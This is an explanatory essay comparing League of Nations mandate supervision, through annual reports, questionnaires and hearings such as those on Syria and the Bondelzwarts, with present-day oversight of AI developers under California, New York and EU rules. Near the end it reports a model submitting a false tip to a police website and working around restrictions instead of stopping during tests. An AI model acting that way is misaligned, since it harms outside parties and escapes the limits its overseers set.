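# League of Nations mandate supervision and lessons for overseeing AI developers

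## The mandates system and the problem of relying on the supervised

The mandates system was the League of Nations' arrangement for governing the colonies and provinces that Germany and the Ottoman Empire lost in the First World War. Each territory went to a member state, called the mandatory power, under a mandate to govern it subject to conditions and League supervision. The mandatory powers had to report on their conduct every year. From 1921 to 1939 a committee of experts, the Permanent Mandates Commission, read the reports, questioned officials sent by the governments, and advised the League's executive body, the Council.

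The Commission had no staff in the territories, and most of what it knew about a government's conduct came from that government. Anyone now supervising the companies that train the most capable AI models is in a similar position, since the companies run most of the tests, keep the records and largely decide who sees them. The Commission held thirty-seven sessions and published some 8,000 pages of minutes. Because its work is over, researchers can follow each part of the supervision through to its end.

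### How the mandates arose

Colonial powers made promises about the treatment of colonial subjects before the League existed. At Berlin in 1885 they undertook to care for the "moral and material well-being" of the inhabitants of central Africa, and at Brussels in 1890 they agreed on measures against the slave trade. P. M. Anker, an official of the League's Mandates Section, noted in the League's *The Mandates System* (1945) that these treaties provided no higher authority to appeal to when a power seemed to have broken its promise, and no permanent body to check whether the powers kept their word.

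By the end of the First World War, Allied armies held the German colonies and the Arab lands of the Ottoman Empire. Some Allied governments wanted to annex the territory they had taken, especially in the Pacific. But Allied leaders had publicly supported a peace without annexations, and US President Woodrow Wilson had promised that the interests of colonial populations would count as much as the claims of governments.

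Jan Smuts, a South African general and politician, proposed in December 1918 that the League inherit the territories of the fallen empires but not run them with its own officials. He argued that staff from several nations did not work loyally together, and that the result was "paralysis tempered by intrigue". He wanted the League instead to name one state to govern each territory and bind that state with a charter. The League would keep "complete power of ultimate control and supervision", and the people of a territory could appeal to it against a gross breach of the charter. Smuts meant the plan for eastern Europe and the Near East, and left out the German colonies, whose inhabitants he called "barbarians". Wilson liked the plan and extended it to those colonies.

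On 30 January 1919 the Council of Ten, the leading Allied statesmen at the Paris peace conference, adopted a text that became, with some changes, Article 22 of the Covenant, the League's founding treaty. The text contains no right of appeal for the inhabitants. The drafters added the paragraph that creates the Commission after January, and even then the Commission's character was still undecided. The historian Susan Pedersen told Finck in an interview on the German history podcast *Genf 1920* that the Commission was at first meant to be a council of the administering great powers.

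The Allies' Supreme Council, not the League, chose the mandatory powers that the League would supervise. It handed out the German colonies on 7 May 1919 and the Ottoman territories at San Remo in April 1920, mostly to the states whose armies already occupied them. The League's Council then approved the terms, in December 1920 for the Pacific islands and South West Africa, and in July 1922 for the other African mandates and for Syria and Palestine. Iraq had a separate arrangement by treaty.

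### Article 22 and the three classes

Article 22 opens with the principle that the "well-being and development" of peoples "not yet able to ..." in the modern world form "a sacred trust of civilisation". The drafters thought the best way to honour this trust was to give the "tutelage" of these peoples to "advanced nations", who would act on the League's behalf. Anker compared the mandatory power to a guardian in civil law, who must use his authority for the ward's benefit and take no profit from it.

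The last three paragraphs of Article 22 of the League Covenant set out how mandates are supervised. Every mandatory power must send the Council an annual report (paragraph 7). The Council defines how much authority each power has, where League members have not already agreed on it (paragraph 8). A permanent commission receives and examines the reports and advises the Council "on all matters relating to the observance of the mandates" (paragraph 9). The treaty therefore requires mandatory powers to report, but does not require them to admit inspectors.

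The drafters sorted the territories by the "stage of the development of the people", geography and economic conditions. The letters A, B and C came from a committee under the British minister Lord Milner, which tried to draft the charters in London in July 1919.

| Class | Position of the mandatory power | Territories, with the mandatory power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Advises and assists a nation whose independence the Covenant provisionally recognises | Iraq, Palestine and Transjordan (Britain); Syria and Lebanon (France) |
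| B | Governs the territory directly, under detailed conditions | Tanganyika (Britain); Togoland and the Cameroons (each split between Britain and France); Ruanda-Urundi (Belgium) |
| C | Governs the territory under its own laws, as an integral part of its own land, with safeguards for the inhabitants | South West Africa (South Africa); New Guinea (Australia); Western Samoa (New Zealand); Nauru (the British Empire, with Australia in charge); the islands north of the equator (Japan) |

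That makes seven mandatory powers and fourteen territories, the count that Pedersen gave in the Toynbee Prize Foundation's *Guarding Empire, Mandating Statehood* (2015).

The classes differed a good deal in practice. Iraq, in class A, had its own king and government. Britain set out its role there in treaties with the king, which the Council accepted in place of a charter. In Tanganyika, in class B, Britain ruled outright but under a long list of obligations. It had to suppress the slave trade, allow forced labour only for essential public works and only for pay, require official consent before land passed from an African to an outsider, and give the citizens of all League members the same trading rights as its own. In South West Africa, in class C, South Africa could apply its own laws. The C charters repeated the rules on slavery and forced labour, and they prohibited alcohol, which the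 B charters only required to be controlled. But they had no clauses on equal trade or land.

### The Commission

The Council approved the Commission's constitution on 1 December 1920, after a long discussion, and appointed the members the following February. They first met on 4 October 1921. The Commission had nine members until September 1927, when the Council added a tenth seat so that it could appoint a German. William Rappard, a Swiss professor, also sat as an extraordinary member from the end of 1924.

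Under the commission's constitution, most members had to come from states without mandates, and no member could hold a post that made him or her directly dependent on a government. This rule allowed university professors to serve but excluded colonial officials and army officers on active service, even those from countries without mandates. Members sat for their personal competence, not as delegates, and the League paid them 100 gold francs a day plus travel expenses, according to the Dominion's *Permanent Mandates Commission* (1920), a New Zealand newspaper report. The International Labour Organisation could send an expert when the subject was labour.

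These rules kept serving officials out but let in many retired ones. In the 1920s the Jewish Telegraphic Agency listed the members' former posts: the chairman, the Marquis Theodoli, had been Italy's under-secretary for the colonies; the vice-chairman, Van Rees, had been vice-president of the Council of the Dutch East Indies; and Sir Frederick Lugard had been governor-general of Nigeria. The Swedish member, Anna Bugge-Wicksell, was the only woman. When she died, the Council looked for another woman from a state without mandates, in keeping with a wish that the Jewish Telegraphic Agency traced to the League's first assembly in 1920.

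The rule about states without mandates was also weaker than it appears. An Italian, a Dutchman, a Portuguese, a Spaniard and a Swede met it, making up five of the original nine members, but of their countries only Sweden had no colonies. The German member who joined in 1927 was a salaried official of the German industrial federation, and Pedersen told Finck that the German member devoted himself to opening the territories to German investment. He was eligible under the constitution because he did not depend on any government.

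Pedersen described the Commission as "full of ex imperial governors", but she argued that this made it less compliant, because such men were not used to their own governments treating them as a nuisance. When foreign and colonial ministries tried to cut the Commission's powers or keep its records secret, the members grew legalistic and pushed back. They shared the assumptions of the people they supervised, but they also knew the work well enough to ask about it.

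The Commission could only advise. It could not bind a mandatory power or even address a recommendation to one directly, and its conclusions became final only when the Council approved them. Britain, France and Japan, all mandatory powers, had permanent seats on the Council, and a mandatory power without a seat could send a representative when the Council discussed its mandate. Only another member state could take a mandatory power to the Permanent Court of International Justice, and only after negotiation had failed.

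The scope of the supervision, by contrast, was very wide. The Covenant left open what the League was to supervise, and the Council settled the point on 5 August 1920 by adopting a report from its Belgian member. He considered whether the Council should check only that a mandatory power had stayed within the limits of its authority, or also ask whether it had used that authority well and served the interests of the inhabitants. He favoured the wider reading, under which the Council should examine "the question of the whole administration", though with "extreme prudence" so as not to make the mandatory power's task harder. The breadth of his answer is more notable because Belgium was about to become a mandatory power itself.

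The decision had a drawback that the Belgian report did not discuss. Outsiders can sometimes see a breach of the rules, as when a government builds a naval base or ships arms. Judging whether a government has used its powers well requires information about wages, clinics, tax receipts and land registration, and the administration keeps those records. By widening the question, the Council made the Commission more dependent on the government it was examining.

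### One year's cycle

The third session, in the summer of 1923, shows how supervision worked from start to finish. The Commission described it in the League of Nations' *Report on the Work of the Third Session of the Commission* (1923). The A mandates for Syria and Palestine had not yet come into force, so the members dealt with the eleven territories in classes B and C.

The cycle began with the annual reports, which the governments wrote largely as answers to a questionnaire the Commission had drawn up in 1921. For most territories the reports covered the calendar year 1922. France sent its report on Togoland on 2 June 1923 and the one on its part of the Cameroons ten days later. Belgium's arrived on 2 July, Japan's on 12 July, and Britain's report on its part of the Cameroons on 20 July, the day the session opened. The report on Western Samoa had come in good time, in October 1922, but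 it described the year that ended in March 1922. The next one arrived too late for the members to use, so they were judging conditions in Samoa about sixteen months after the period the report covered.

Each member took one or more subjects from the questionnaire, such as labour or education, and followed them through the reports. For most territories the Commission held a private reading, then a hearing with the accredited representative, the official whom the mandatory power sent to Geneva to answer questions. For the British Cameroons the reading was on 24 July and the hearing on 2 August. The representative was William Ormsby-Gore, a junior minister at the Colonial Office, who also answered for Tanganyika and British Togoland. The hearings for New Guinea, Nauru and Western Samoa were all on 3 August. In three weeks the Commission held thirty-three meetings, two of them in public.

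After the hearings the members agreed on their observations, a page or two for each territory, and sent them to the government concerned, which could attach comments. Many were requests for more information, but some had more substance. The members judged that a detachment of Nigerian troops stationed in the British Cameroons had infringed the principles of the mandate by recruiting 189 men. They knew about the recruiting because Ormsby-Gore had told them, and the British government had itself asked whether it was allowed. They also noted with regret that New Guinea's population was stationary or falling, and wondered whether the labour system was the cause. They responded by hoping that Australia's next reports would "completely reassure" them.

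The session closed on 10 August and the matter passed to the Council. The Swedish statesman Hjalmar Branting reported on the session in *Permanent mandates commission* (1923), and the Council adopted his report on 31 August. In December the Council was still discussing the Commission's work. According to *Mandated Territories* (Star, Christchurch, 1923), the Commission was satisfied that the powers had in general governed in the spirit and letter of the Covenant, and the Council referred several points to the governments.

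Council resolutions on mandates were courteous. One from the 1920s, printed in the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Text of Councils Resolution on Mandates Published*, passed the Commission's observations to the governments, "requesting them kindly to take suitable steps accordingly". If a government answered, it usually did so in its next annual report, and the cycle started again. From 1925 the Commission normally met twice a year, which spread the territories over two sessions, but the procedure stayed the same.

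### Where the supervisor's knowledge came from

The mandatory power supplied the Commission with annual reports and the texts of laws, and its representative answered questions at the hearing. Inhabitants could send written complaints, called petitions, to the League, but these had to pass through the mandatory power, which added its comments. Complaints from people outside the territory went straight to the Commission's chairman, who sent the serious ones to the mandatory power for a reply. The Commission's other sources were the newspapers, parliamentary debates and scholarly studies that the League's Mandates Section collected. The section's director told the members that such material could never "serve as the sole basis for any action".

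Anker thought the result satisfactory, writing in the League of Nations study that the Commission could form opinions "based on a complete acquaintance with the facts". This is hard to accept, because he had worked for the Mandates Section for fourteen years and conceded in the same chapter that in exceptional cases the Commission could do its task only within limits. The Commission's members were less confident at the time. In 1923 the League of Nations report on South West Africa recorded that the "insufficiency of its information" had hindered the Commission's work. At the same session the members examined the Bondelzwarts affair, South Africa's armed suppression of a community in the south of that territory, using documents that the South African government had supplied.

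The Council knew about this difficulty and accepted it. In 1925 the Commission doubted that it could judge a petition from Palestinian Arabs on written documents alone, even with the British representative there to explain them. In a report circulated by the League of Nations (1925), the Council's Swedish member replied that the Council would ask only for "the best judgment it could form from the information placed at its disposal". The principle behind this patience, Anker argued, was that giving someone a mandate means trusting them, so the supervisor must not work in a spirit of mistrust. But the Commission had few ways to find out whether a particular government deserved that trust.

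Those who oversee AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have a version of the same problem. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines it where it is most severe, when a developer uses a model inside the company. Customers, researchers, journalists and competitors can observe some of what a model does once it is on sale, but they cannot observe a model that only employees use. Regulators cannot reliably establish for themselves which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. Kwon and Casper call the problem circular, because oversight depends on information that only oversight could force developers to disclose.

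As of December 2026, several bodies share the work of overseeing AI developers. The EU AI Office, part of the EU's executive, supervises providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. California's Office of Emergency Services receives developers' incident reports and their summaries of the risks from internal use, and the state's attorney general can sue developers. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, provides for an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to register developers and receive their reports. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests models under agreements with developers, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, does similar work. Independent evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, test models with the access that developers grant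 them.

The laws differ in how much they require developers to disclose. Kwon and Casper compared them as of January 2026. Under the EU rules, a developer must reassess a high-risk general-purpose model when its abilities change materially, but the developer judges what counts as material. California gives developers fifteen days to report a serious incident, and New York gives them seventy-two hours. In both states, the authorities receive the developer's summary of its risk assessment but not the underlying test data, and neither law provides an independent way to check the summary.

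## Annual reports and what they left out

Because the Council chose the wider reading of its task in 1920, an annual report had to cover almost everything a colonial government did. Anker's League of Nations study lists the subjects the members went through, including the courts, public finance, labour, health, schools, land tenure, alcohol, missions, trade and frontiers.

The mandates also required each mandatory power to attach its laws, and a Council resolution of 29 August 1924 required the complete text of every general law or administrative decision. This was useful because a government writes its annual report for the supervisor, but it writes decrees for its own officials and has to state in them what it wants done.

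The League of Nations' *Report on the Work of the Fifth (Extraordinary) Session of the Commission* (1924) gives an example from that autumn. Commission members noticed an article in a French ordinance for Syria that put a double duty, 30 per cent, on goods from countries bordering Germany unless the goods came with a certificate of origin and an invoice bearing a French consul's visa. Because the paperwork cost money, they concluded that the rule discriminated between League members, which the mandate forbade. France's representative promised to take it up with his government. A general account of customs policy written for Geneva would very likely have left the rule out.

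The 1921 questionnaires gave the reports a common structure. The B territories' questionnaire had 51 questions and the C territories' had 50, each under thirteen headings. The members asked the governments to take the questions into account "as far as possible". Some officials welcomed the guidance. According to Hansard (1926), the official record of Parliament, the Liberal MP William Wedgwood Benn told the House of Commons that Britain's representative in Iraq had said in 1923 that he could not write his report until he received the questionnaire.

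Some of the 1921 questions were easy to answer without revealing much. One was about the measures a government had adopted, "generally speaking", for the moral, social and material welfare of the inhabitants. An administration could truthfully list its measures without saying whether any had worked.

### Late, thin and incomplete

Late reports drew constant complaints. In September 1925 Östen Undén, the Swedish member of the Council, warned his colleagues that they seriously handicapped the Commission. When the Commission met in October, its chairman, Theodoli, again protested at the "great delay" in some reports, as the Wanganui Chronicle's *Mandates* (1925) noted. In December Undén told the Council that things had become "worse rather than better". Some powers replied that their reports had a long way to travel or did not cover the calendar year. The Commission therefore set a due date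 for each territory, 20 May for all but three, and the Council approved the dates. Undén hoped that any government that would miss its date would at least give warning.

The form of the reports was also a problem. On 26 October 1925 Theodoli said, as he had at every earlier session, that none of the British reports followed the Commission's rules. He supposed that the British government had been unable to overcome official routine in London. Leo Amery, the colonial secretary, told Parliament that the complaint was "purely formal" and concerned only the title of the reports (Hansard, 15 February 1926). Britain then agreed to change the title. If Amery was right, even this minor change had taken years of protests.

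The Commission's observations after the autumn session of 1924 amount to a list of missing information. France had not organised its report on Syria for July 1923 to July 1924 around the questionnaire, but promised to do so the following year. The members hoped the next report would include the decrees in force. They also wanted details of the religious courts, conditions in the carpet workshops, school attendance, the causes of death, infant mortality, the most recent closed accounts, and the numbers of births, marriages and deaths.

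Britain's report on Palestine for 1923 contained so little on Transjordan that the members reminded Britain that Transjordan was also under mandate and needed an annual report. They asked for full information on any slavery that survived there. They also worried that more immigrants might be arriving in Palestine than its economy could absorb, and asked what work the previous year's arrivals had found.

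The Commission spent two meetings on Syria and saw neither proper accounts nor basic population figures. It still noted "with satisfaction" the success of France's efforts to govern in line with the mandate, but the country rose in revolt the next summer.

Anker explained that a request for information was sometimes a discreet form of criticism. But the government could take the request at face value and promise the information for next year, thereby treating a possible failure of administration as missing paperwork.

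The reports grew fuller over time, but this helped less than one might expect. In 1938 the Commission wrote that it was struck by Ruanda-Urundi's social progress and asked Belgium for a survey. Belgium included one in its next report, writing that yearly soap consumption had risen from 14 tons to 270 in ten years and that one chief owned a cemented bathroom with an enamelled bath. The soap figures came from import and production records that someone could check. The administration also wrote that the population had "full confidence in European justice", but the extracts that Anker reprinted offer no evidence for this beyond the administration's word. The Commission's members thanked Belgium for a statement that let them gauge fifteen years of development, though the administration they were judging had written it.

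### Syria, 1925–26

In the summer of 1925 a revolt began among the Druze, a religious community with a stronghold in southern Syria, and spread quickly. In October rebels entered Damascus, and the French high commissioner, General Maurice Sarrail, shelled the city for about twenty-four hours. An eyewitness whose letter appears in the Auckland Star's *Ordeal of Damascus* (1925) believed that thousands of people were dead or buried in the ruins. A Damascus newspaper put the damage at £3 million.

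The Commission opened its autumn session in Geneva on 19 October 1925. The French report before it covered only the relatively calm period before the rising. This report most likely dealt with 1924, since France's previous report had ended in July of that year and October was probably too early for a report on the whole of 1925. Later accounts disagree about the year, and some call it the report for 1925, which is probably when France sent it. Undén, who described the episode to the Council, did not give the year.

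According to Undén, the Commission's members decided to "postpone" consideration of the report and assured the French representative that they were following events with great interest and anxiety. Later writers often describe this more strongly, as a refusal of the report. The members asked France for a special report on the causes of the trouble and the remedies it proposed, to be ready for an extraordinary session in February 1926. In effect, they told a great power that they would not accept a report that left out a war. The rules required the Council's president to approve the extra session, and Aristide Briand, the French foreign minister, approved it as acting president.

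The Commission's members could read about Damascus in the newspapers, but the reports were unreliable. The Auckland Star printed cables saying that a special League mission would soon reorganise the mandate, but the League sent no such mission. The cables also included a Beirut newspaper's claim that 1,200 prisoners had died in the citadel, which the Auckland Star itself called sensational. The Commission depended on the French government for the facts, and according to the same cables, that government was still waiting for a detailed report from Sarrail, the general who had ordered the bombardment.

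The special session met in Rome from 16 February to 6 March 1926. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that France submitted a detailed memorandum and that Syrian opponents of French rule sent a petition demanding an end to the mandate. The Commission had also passed 108 petitions about Syria and Lebanon to the French government, which gave no information on any of them.

Robert de Caix represented France. He had been secretary-general of the French administration in Syria and had designed much of its policy. When he represented France in 1924, the members called themselves "extremely fortunate" to have someone with his knowledge of the territory, but now they questioned him sharply. On 19 February he made a formal declaration of French policy. Amery later told the Commons that the policy's principles were similar to those Britain followed in Iraq (Hansard, 19 July 1926).

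*Report of Permanent Mandates Commission on Syrian Situation Published* (Jewish Telegraphic Agency, 1926) summarises findings that were harsher than anything the Commission had written about Syria before. The members criticised the lack of continuity in a territory that had had five high commissioners between 1919 and 1925. They named a former governor's harsh rule as one cause of the Druze revolt, and blamed Sarrail for his abrupt treatment of a delegation of Druze notables. They also found that linking the Syrian currency to the French one had hurt the population. But nearly all of the criticism concerned officials who had already left. The members expressed confidence in the new high commissioner, Henri de Jouvenel, and in France's promise to prepare Syrians for self-government.

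In its report on the session, the Commission explained why it had been cautious. It had a duty to both supervise the mandatory power and help it, and the members admitted that doing both at once could be difficult. They thought that open criticism might reach the population and make the territory harder to govern. This was a real concern during a revolt, but it gave the Commission the most reason to hold back when things were going worst.

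The Council was even more cautious. It took up the Syrian petition in March but postponed any reply to a later meeting, as the British foreign secretary, Sir Austen Chamberlain, had proposed, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *League Council Postpones Reply to Petition of Syrio-palestine Congress* (1926). The agency reported that when de Jouvenel himself came before the Commission, members accused him of ignoring the Council's March instructions by demanding unconditional surrender before he would negotiate, and accused his administration of censoring their Rome report. He answered the Syrian nationalists' accusations in detail, and the agency heard that he had won the members over. In September he told a committee of the League's Assembly that the Commission itself had helped prolong the revolt, and France kept the mandate.

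The Commission's refusal to accept an empty report led to a special report, a hearing devoted to one crisis and a published list of failings. But France supplied most of the material and could choose which of its past officials to defend.

### The dispute over the list of questions

In June 1926, between the Rome session and de Jouvenel's attack, the Commission adopted a longer list of questions for the B and C territories. Three of its members, Lugard, Van Rees and the Belgian Pierre Orts, had been working on a revision since 1923. The new list had 118 numbered questions under 22 headings. Its critics said it had 230, but Benn explained to the Commons that they had counted every question mark.

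The members had taken care to include only subjects that governments had already covered in their reports or at hearings. A check of earlier reports from three British Empire governments showed that Australia had already answered all 118 questions, Britain 117 and New Zealand 115. The preamble described it as desirable for reports to follow the general plan, but did not require governments to reproduce the questions.

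Still, some important wording had changed. The old question about welfare measures now came with a request for two totals, the revenue the government raised from the inhabitants in taxes and the amount it spent on their welfare, so a government could no longer answer it fully with a description. Other questions concerned forced labour in place of unpaid taxes, wages and hours, corporal punishment, and the share of the land the government had granted to outsiders.

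The Council discussed the Commission's new list of questions for annual reports on 3 September 1926. Chamberlain called it "infinitely more inquisitorial" than the old one and said that the Commission was trying to take over government from the mandatory powers. Speakers for France, Japan, Belgium, New Zealand and South Africa supported him. Undén, who had introduced the subject, was the only speaker that day from a state without a mandate. The Council also considered a proposal to let the Commission hear petitioners in person, which provoked even more anger. It asked the mandatory powers for their views on both.

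According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, Britain replied in a memorandum of 8 November that reports should cover the administration as a whole, not every detail, and that the Council, not the Commission, had the right to decide questions about the mandates. Britain would accept the list if the Commission cut it down to the subject headings. Australia took a similar position. The Otago Daily Times' *Mandates Commission* (1926) reported Australia's view that no League body was competent to interfere in actual administration, and that much of the information would not help the Commission.

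The other replies on this point were milder, and Benn read from them to embarrass his own government. Japan found the questions somewhat too detailed. France had no objection in principle but did not think the list necessary. Belgium was the most supportive of the Commission, replying that the Commission could not help the Council effectively without wide discretion over what to ask, and that local officials might have practical objections to some questions.

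The minister Ormsby-Gore, who had once sat on the Commission, defended the government in the Commons on 14 December. He thought a governor who answered the same set of questions every year would give a false picture of the country. He preferred to have the governor report on every aspect of the territory and to leave the details to questions at the hearing. He also made fun of the drafting, and the question on education was indeed obscure. He complained that the Commission wanted to know about officials' pensions, and about how Britain would defend a territory that had no troops of its own.

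This argument has some merit, since officials who have to fill in a long form may do so without thinking. But an open request for a full report lets the governor decide what counts as full, and the reports of 1924 had shown the result. Robert Hamilton, another MP in the debate, made a stronger point against the government. The main mandatory powers sat on the Council, so they acted as judge and counsel in their own case whenever the Council considered how much they had to disclose.

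On 10 December the Council had asked the Commission to reconsider the list. The members replied in the summer of 1927 that it was "entirely for the mandatory Powers to decide" whether to use it. They denied having departed from their approved methods and left the Council to say whether it still wanted to recommend the list. Anker wrote in 1945 that the reports generally followed the lines of the Commission's questionnaires, so in practice the governments may have given up little. But the Commission lost the standing to tell a government that an answer was missing and had to be supplied.

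### What AI developers must report

California's lawmakers faced a similar choice between headings and detailed questions when they wrote SB 53, the state's law on the most capable AI models. They mostly chose headings, an approach close to what Britain wanted in 1926. Since January 2026 the largest developers have had to publish a safety framework, which sets out the company's own rules for judging and limiting severe risks. It must cover subjects listed in the law, including how the company sets its risk thresholds, tests for dangerous abilities, uses outside evaluators and secures its models against theft. The company decides what the thresholds are and which tests to run.

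New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows much of the Californian scheme. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, is voluntary, and developers sign it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a new model | The developer publishes it by the time of release, with a summary of its severe-risk assessments and of any outside evaluators' part | Similar to California | The developer sends the AI Office a detailed report on risks, tests, safeguards and the reasons for release |
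| Serious incidents | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | To the state's new office within 72 hours | To the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What the public sees | Frameworks, model reports and a yearly anonymised summary of incidents | Frameworks, model reports and the office's yearly report | Summaries, where they are needed to assess or reduce the risks |

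The European regulator therefore gets more detail than the public, while in California the regulator and the public read much the same account of a released model. Publication brings in more readers, but a company has reasons to keep a document general if it knows competitors and critics will read it. Neither state law has an equivalent of the League's rule that governments attach their laws to their reports, which gave the Commission's members documents that governments had not written for them. The closest equivalents would be raw test results, which the authorities do not receive, or a company's instructions to its own staff.

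The Californian law is better than the League's rules in two respects. It ties the model report to the release, so anyone can see when a report is late. It also requires developers to disclose what they leave out, whereas a mandatory power could omit a subject without saying so. A developer may remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

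### Gaps in the developers' reports

System cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, show defects similar to those of the annual reports of the 1920s. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card in August. All three releases came before SB 53 took effect, when these reports rested on voluntary promises. The law's main test is the amount of computing power used in training, so a company has less room to decide that a model does not need a report.

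*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader measure of openness, scoring thirteen companies on 100 indicators. The average was 40, down from 58 the year before. The companies revealed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people used the models after release. The researchers changed some indicators between editions, so part of the fall may come from harder questions. The index also covers many things unrelated to catastrophic risk. Even so, a low score means that outsiders could not find the information. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, which suggests that most of the secrecy was a choice.

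Scoring published documents can reveal an empty heading, but not the omission of an event that outsiders don't know about. In July 2026 a Claude model, Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), along with other unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. The police had marked the tip as spam. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

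Anthropic probably did not break any reporting deadline. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident involves death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A false tip in a spam folder does not seem to qualify. The fifteen days also start only when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that is slow to notice what its models have done is not late under the law. A shorter deadline of the same kind, like New York's seventy-two hours, would not have changed that.

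## Questioning the governments' representatives

A mandatory power could leave an event out of its annual report, but it also had to send an accredited representative to Geneva, and the Commission's rules required members to examine the report in his presence. For a meeting or two each year, they could ask him about anything missing from the report.

### How a hearing worked

After reading the report in private, the members called the representative to the table and questioned him about the territory subject by subject. The hearing on Tanganyika on 1 August 1923, recorded in the League of Nations' *Minutes of the Third Session* (1923), was typical. Ormsby-Gore answered some questions at once, saying, for example, that Britain already kept far fewer troops there than the 2,500 or so Germany had kept before the war, and was now cutting the number to about 1,700. On other points, such as the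 powers of the African courts, he promised to ask the governor.

The representative also took part in the discussion, with "absolute freedom", according to the League of Nations study of 1945. Ormsby-Gore, for example, raised a problem in Tanganyika, where rival Christian missions were quarrelling. The governor wanted to give each church its own area, but the mandate guaranteed freedom of religion. The members debated the matter with him and later said they would not criticise rules that public order genuinely required, but that anything stricter would breach the mandate. Ormsby-Gore said he hoped that, if complaints arrived, they would remember that Britain had told them of the difficulty. A government could therefore use a hearing to get guidance, and some protection, before it acted.

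When the questions ended, the representative withdrew while the members drafted their observations. He could attach comments to these and, before the minutes were printed, correct the record of what he had said. The League then published the observations, his comments and the minutes.

The Commission wrote the representatives' promises into its observations. The observations on Tanganyika in the League of Nations report of 1923 include promises of figures on Indian settlers and more detail on the territory's finances. This put the promises on the public record, so the members could bring them up again, as they sometimes had to. The League of Nations' *Minutes of the Ninth Session* (1926) show Theodoli opening the hearing on Palestine by remarking that the promised maps of the Transjordan frontier had still not come. Colonel Symes, the chief secretary of the Palestine administration, replied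 that they would be sent if they were not already on the way.

At first most governments sent ministers, diplomats or officials from home. In 1923 Japan sent the head of its League of Nations office, while Australia, New Zealand and South Africa sent their high commissioners in London. They could speak for their governments but had not run the territories they were answering for. The members saw how much this mattered when they considered South West Africa.

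### The Bondelzwarts hearing of 1923

The Bondelzwarts were a poor community in the dry south of the territory who had suffered heavily under German rule. Gordon's *Performing South‑west African Expertise in Geneva* describes their two main grievances in 1922. They wanted South Africa to recognise Jacobus Christian, who had returned from exile without permission, as their chief. They also objected to a steep tax on dogs, which the territory's Administrator, Gijsbert Hofmeyr, had imposed partly to make people seek work with settler farmers. In about four months, more than a hundred of them had received fines averaging £2, or fourteen days in prison, over the tax.

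In May 1922 the police tried to arrest Abraham Morris, a veteran of the fighting against Germany, who had crossed from South Africa with armed men to join Christian. The community refused to give him up. Hofmeyr went south and gathered about 390 men, with two aeroplanes that bombed the Bondelzwarts' camp. About a hundred Bondelzwarts and two men on the government side died. Gordon's estimate of 500 to 600 for the whole population is probably too low. A South African official told the Commission that the fighting men alone numbered 568, and Theodoli put the community at nearly 1,500.

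South Africa promised the League's Assembly, the yearly meeting of all member states, a full and impartial inquiry. Its delegate, Sir Edgar Walton, asked the Assembly to suspend judgment until the inquiry was finished. Smuts, now prime minister, gave the inquiry to three men who already advised his government on policy towards Africans. They conducted 124 interviews, visited the battlefields and split two to one. The majority blamed poverty and a sense of injustice for the resistance. The Evening Post (1923), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that they also thought the administration should have warned the people and called on them to surrender before bombing them. The third man, General Lemmer, thought Hofmeyr had acted correctly.

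Smuts's government sent the inquiry's report to Geneva with a written defence by Hofmeyr but no comment of its own, so the members had two contradictory official accounts. They spent several private meetings preparing for the hearing. Some wanted to hear the Anti-Slavery Society, a British campaign group that had offered witnesses, but others feared that this would cast doubt on South Africa's account in advance. They decided to accept only written statements from the society. Orts proposed asking first whether South Africa accepted the findings of its own inquiry.

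Walton, who represented South Africa at the hearing on 31 July, replied that he had no instructions on this. He gathered from a speech by Smuts in parliament that the prime minister rejected the majority's findings and fully supported Hofmeyr. Orts asked why, in that case, the government had sent the report at all. Theodoli said it was "as if there had not been an enquiry". The government had asked the world to wait for an impartial investigation and then disowned the result. Walton did accept that South Africa was responsible to the League for what its Administrator had done.

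Major Herbst, the secretary of the territory's administration, took the questions about the fighting. Smuts had sent him because he had been there throughout. The members had asked for an official commission's report on the land reserved for Africans, but Herbst had not brought it. He also could not produce Hofmeyr's instructions to the police, because Hofmeyr had given them orally. When Theodoli asked for the evidence that the inquiry had taken, Herbst replied that the minutes were at the Commission's disposal. But Gordon writes that the members never saw them, despite repeated requests. Soon after the Commission finished its work, the Cape Argus, a South African newspaper, complained that the government was still withholding the evidence from the public.

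Even so, the members learned a good deal from Herbst. Van Rees established that the administration had telegraphed for aeroplanes before any fighting began. He also asked whether the dog tax was meant to protect game or to compel people to work, and Herbst answered that "it was twofold". Herbst estimated that about 200 of the Bondelzwarts had rifles, though the troops had accounted for only about seventy.

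He said he was sure that a meeting between Hofmeyr and Christian would have prevented the fighting. Lugard asked why Hofmeyr had not gone to see Christian himself. Herbst answered that armed men had recently held two officials under escort, and that Hofmeyr would have lost his standing with the settlers. Asked what South Africa had done to restore the community's economic life, he said it had done nothing special beyond encouraging the men to go out and work. It had distributed livestock to families who had lost their means of support, but Lugard pointed out that the animals were the Bondelzwarts' own.

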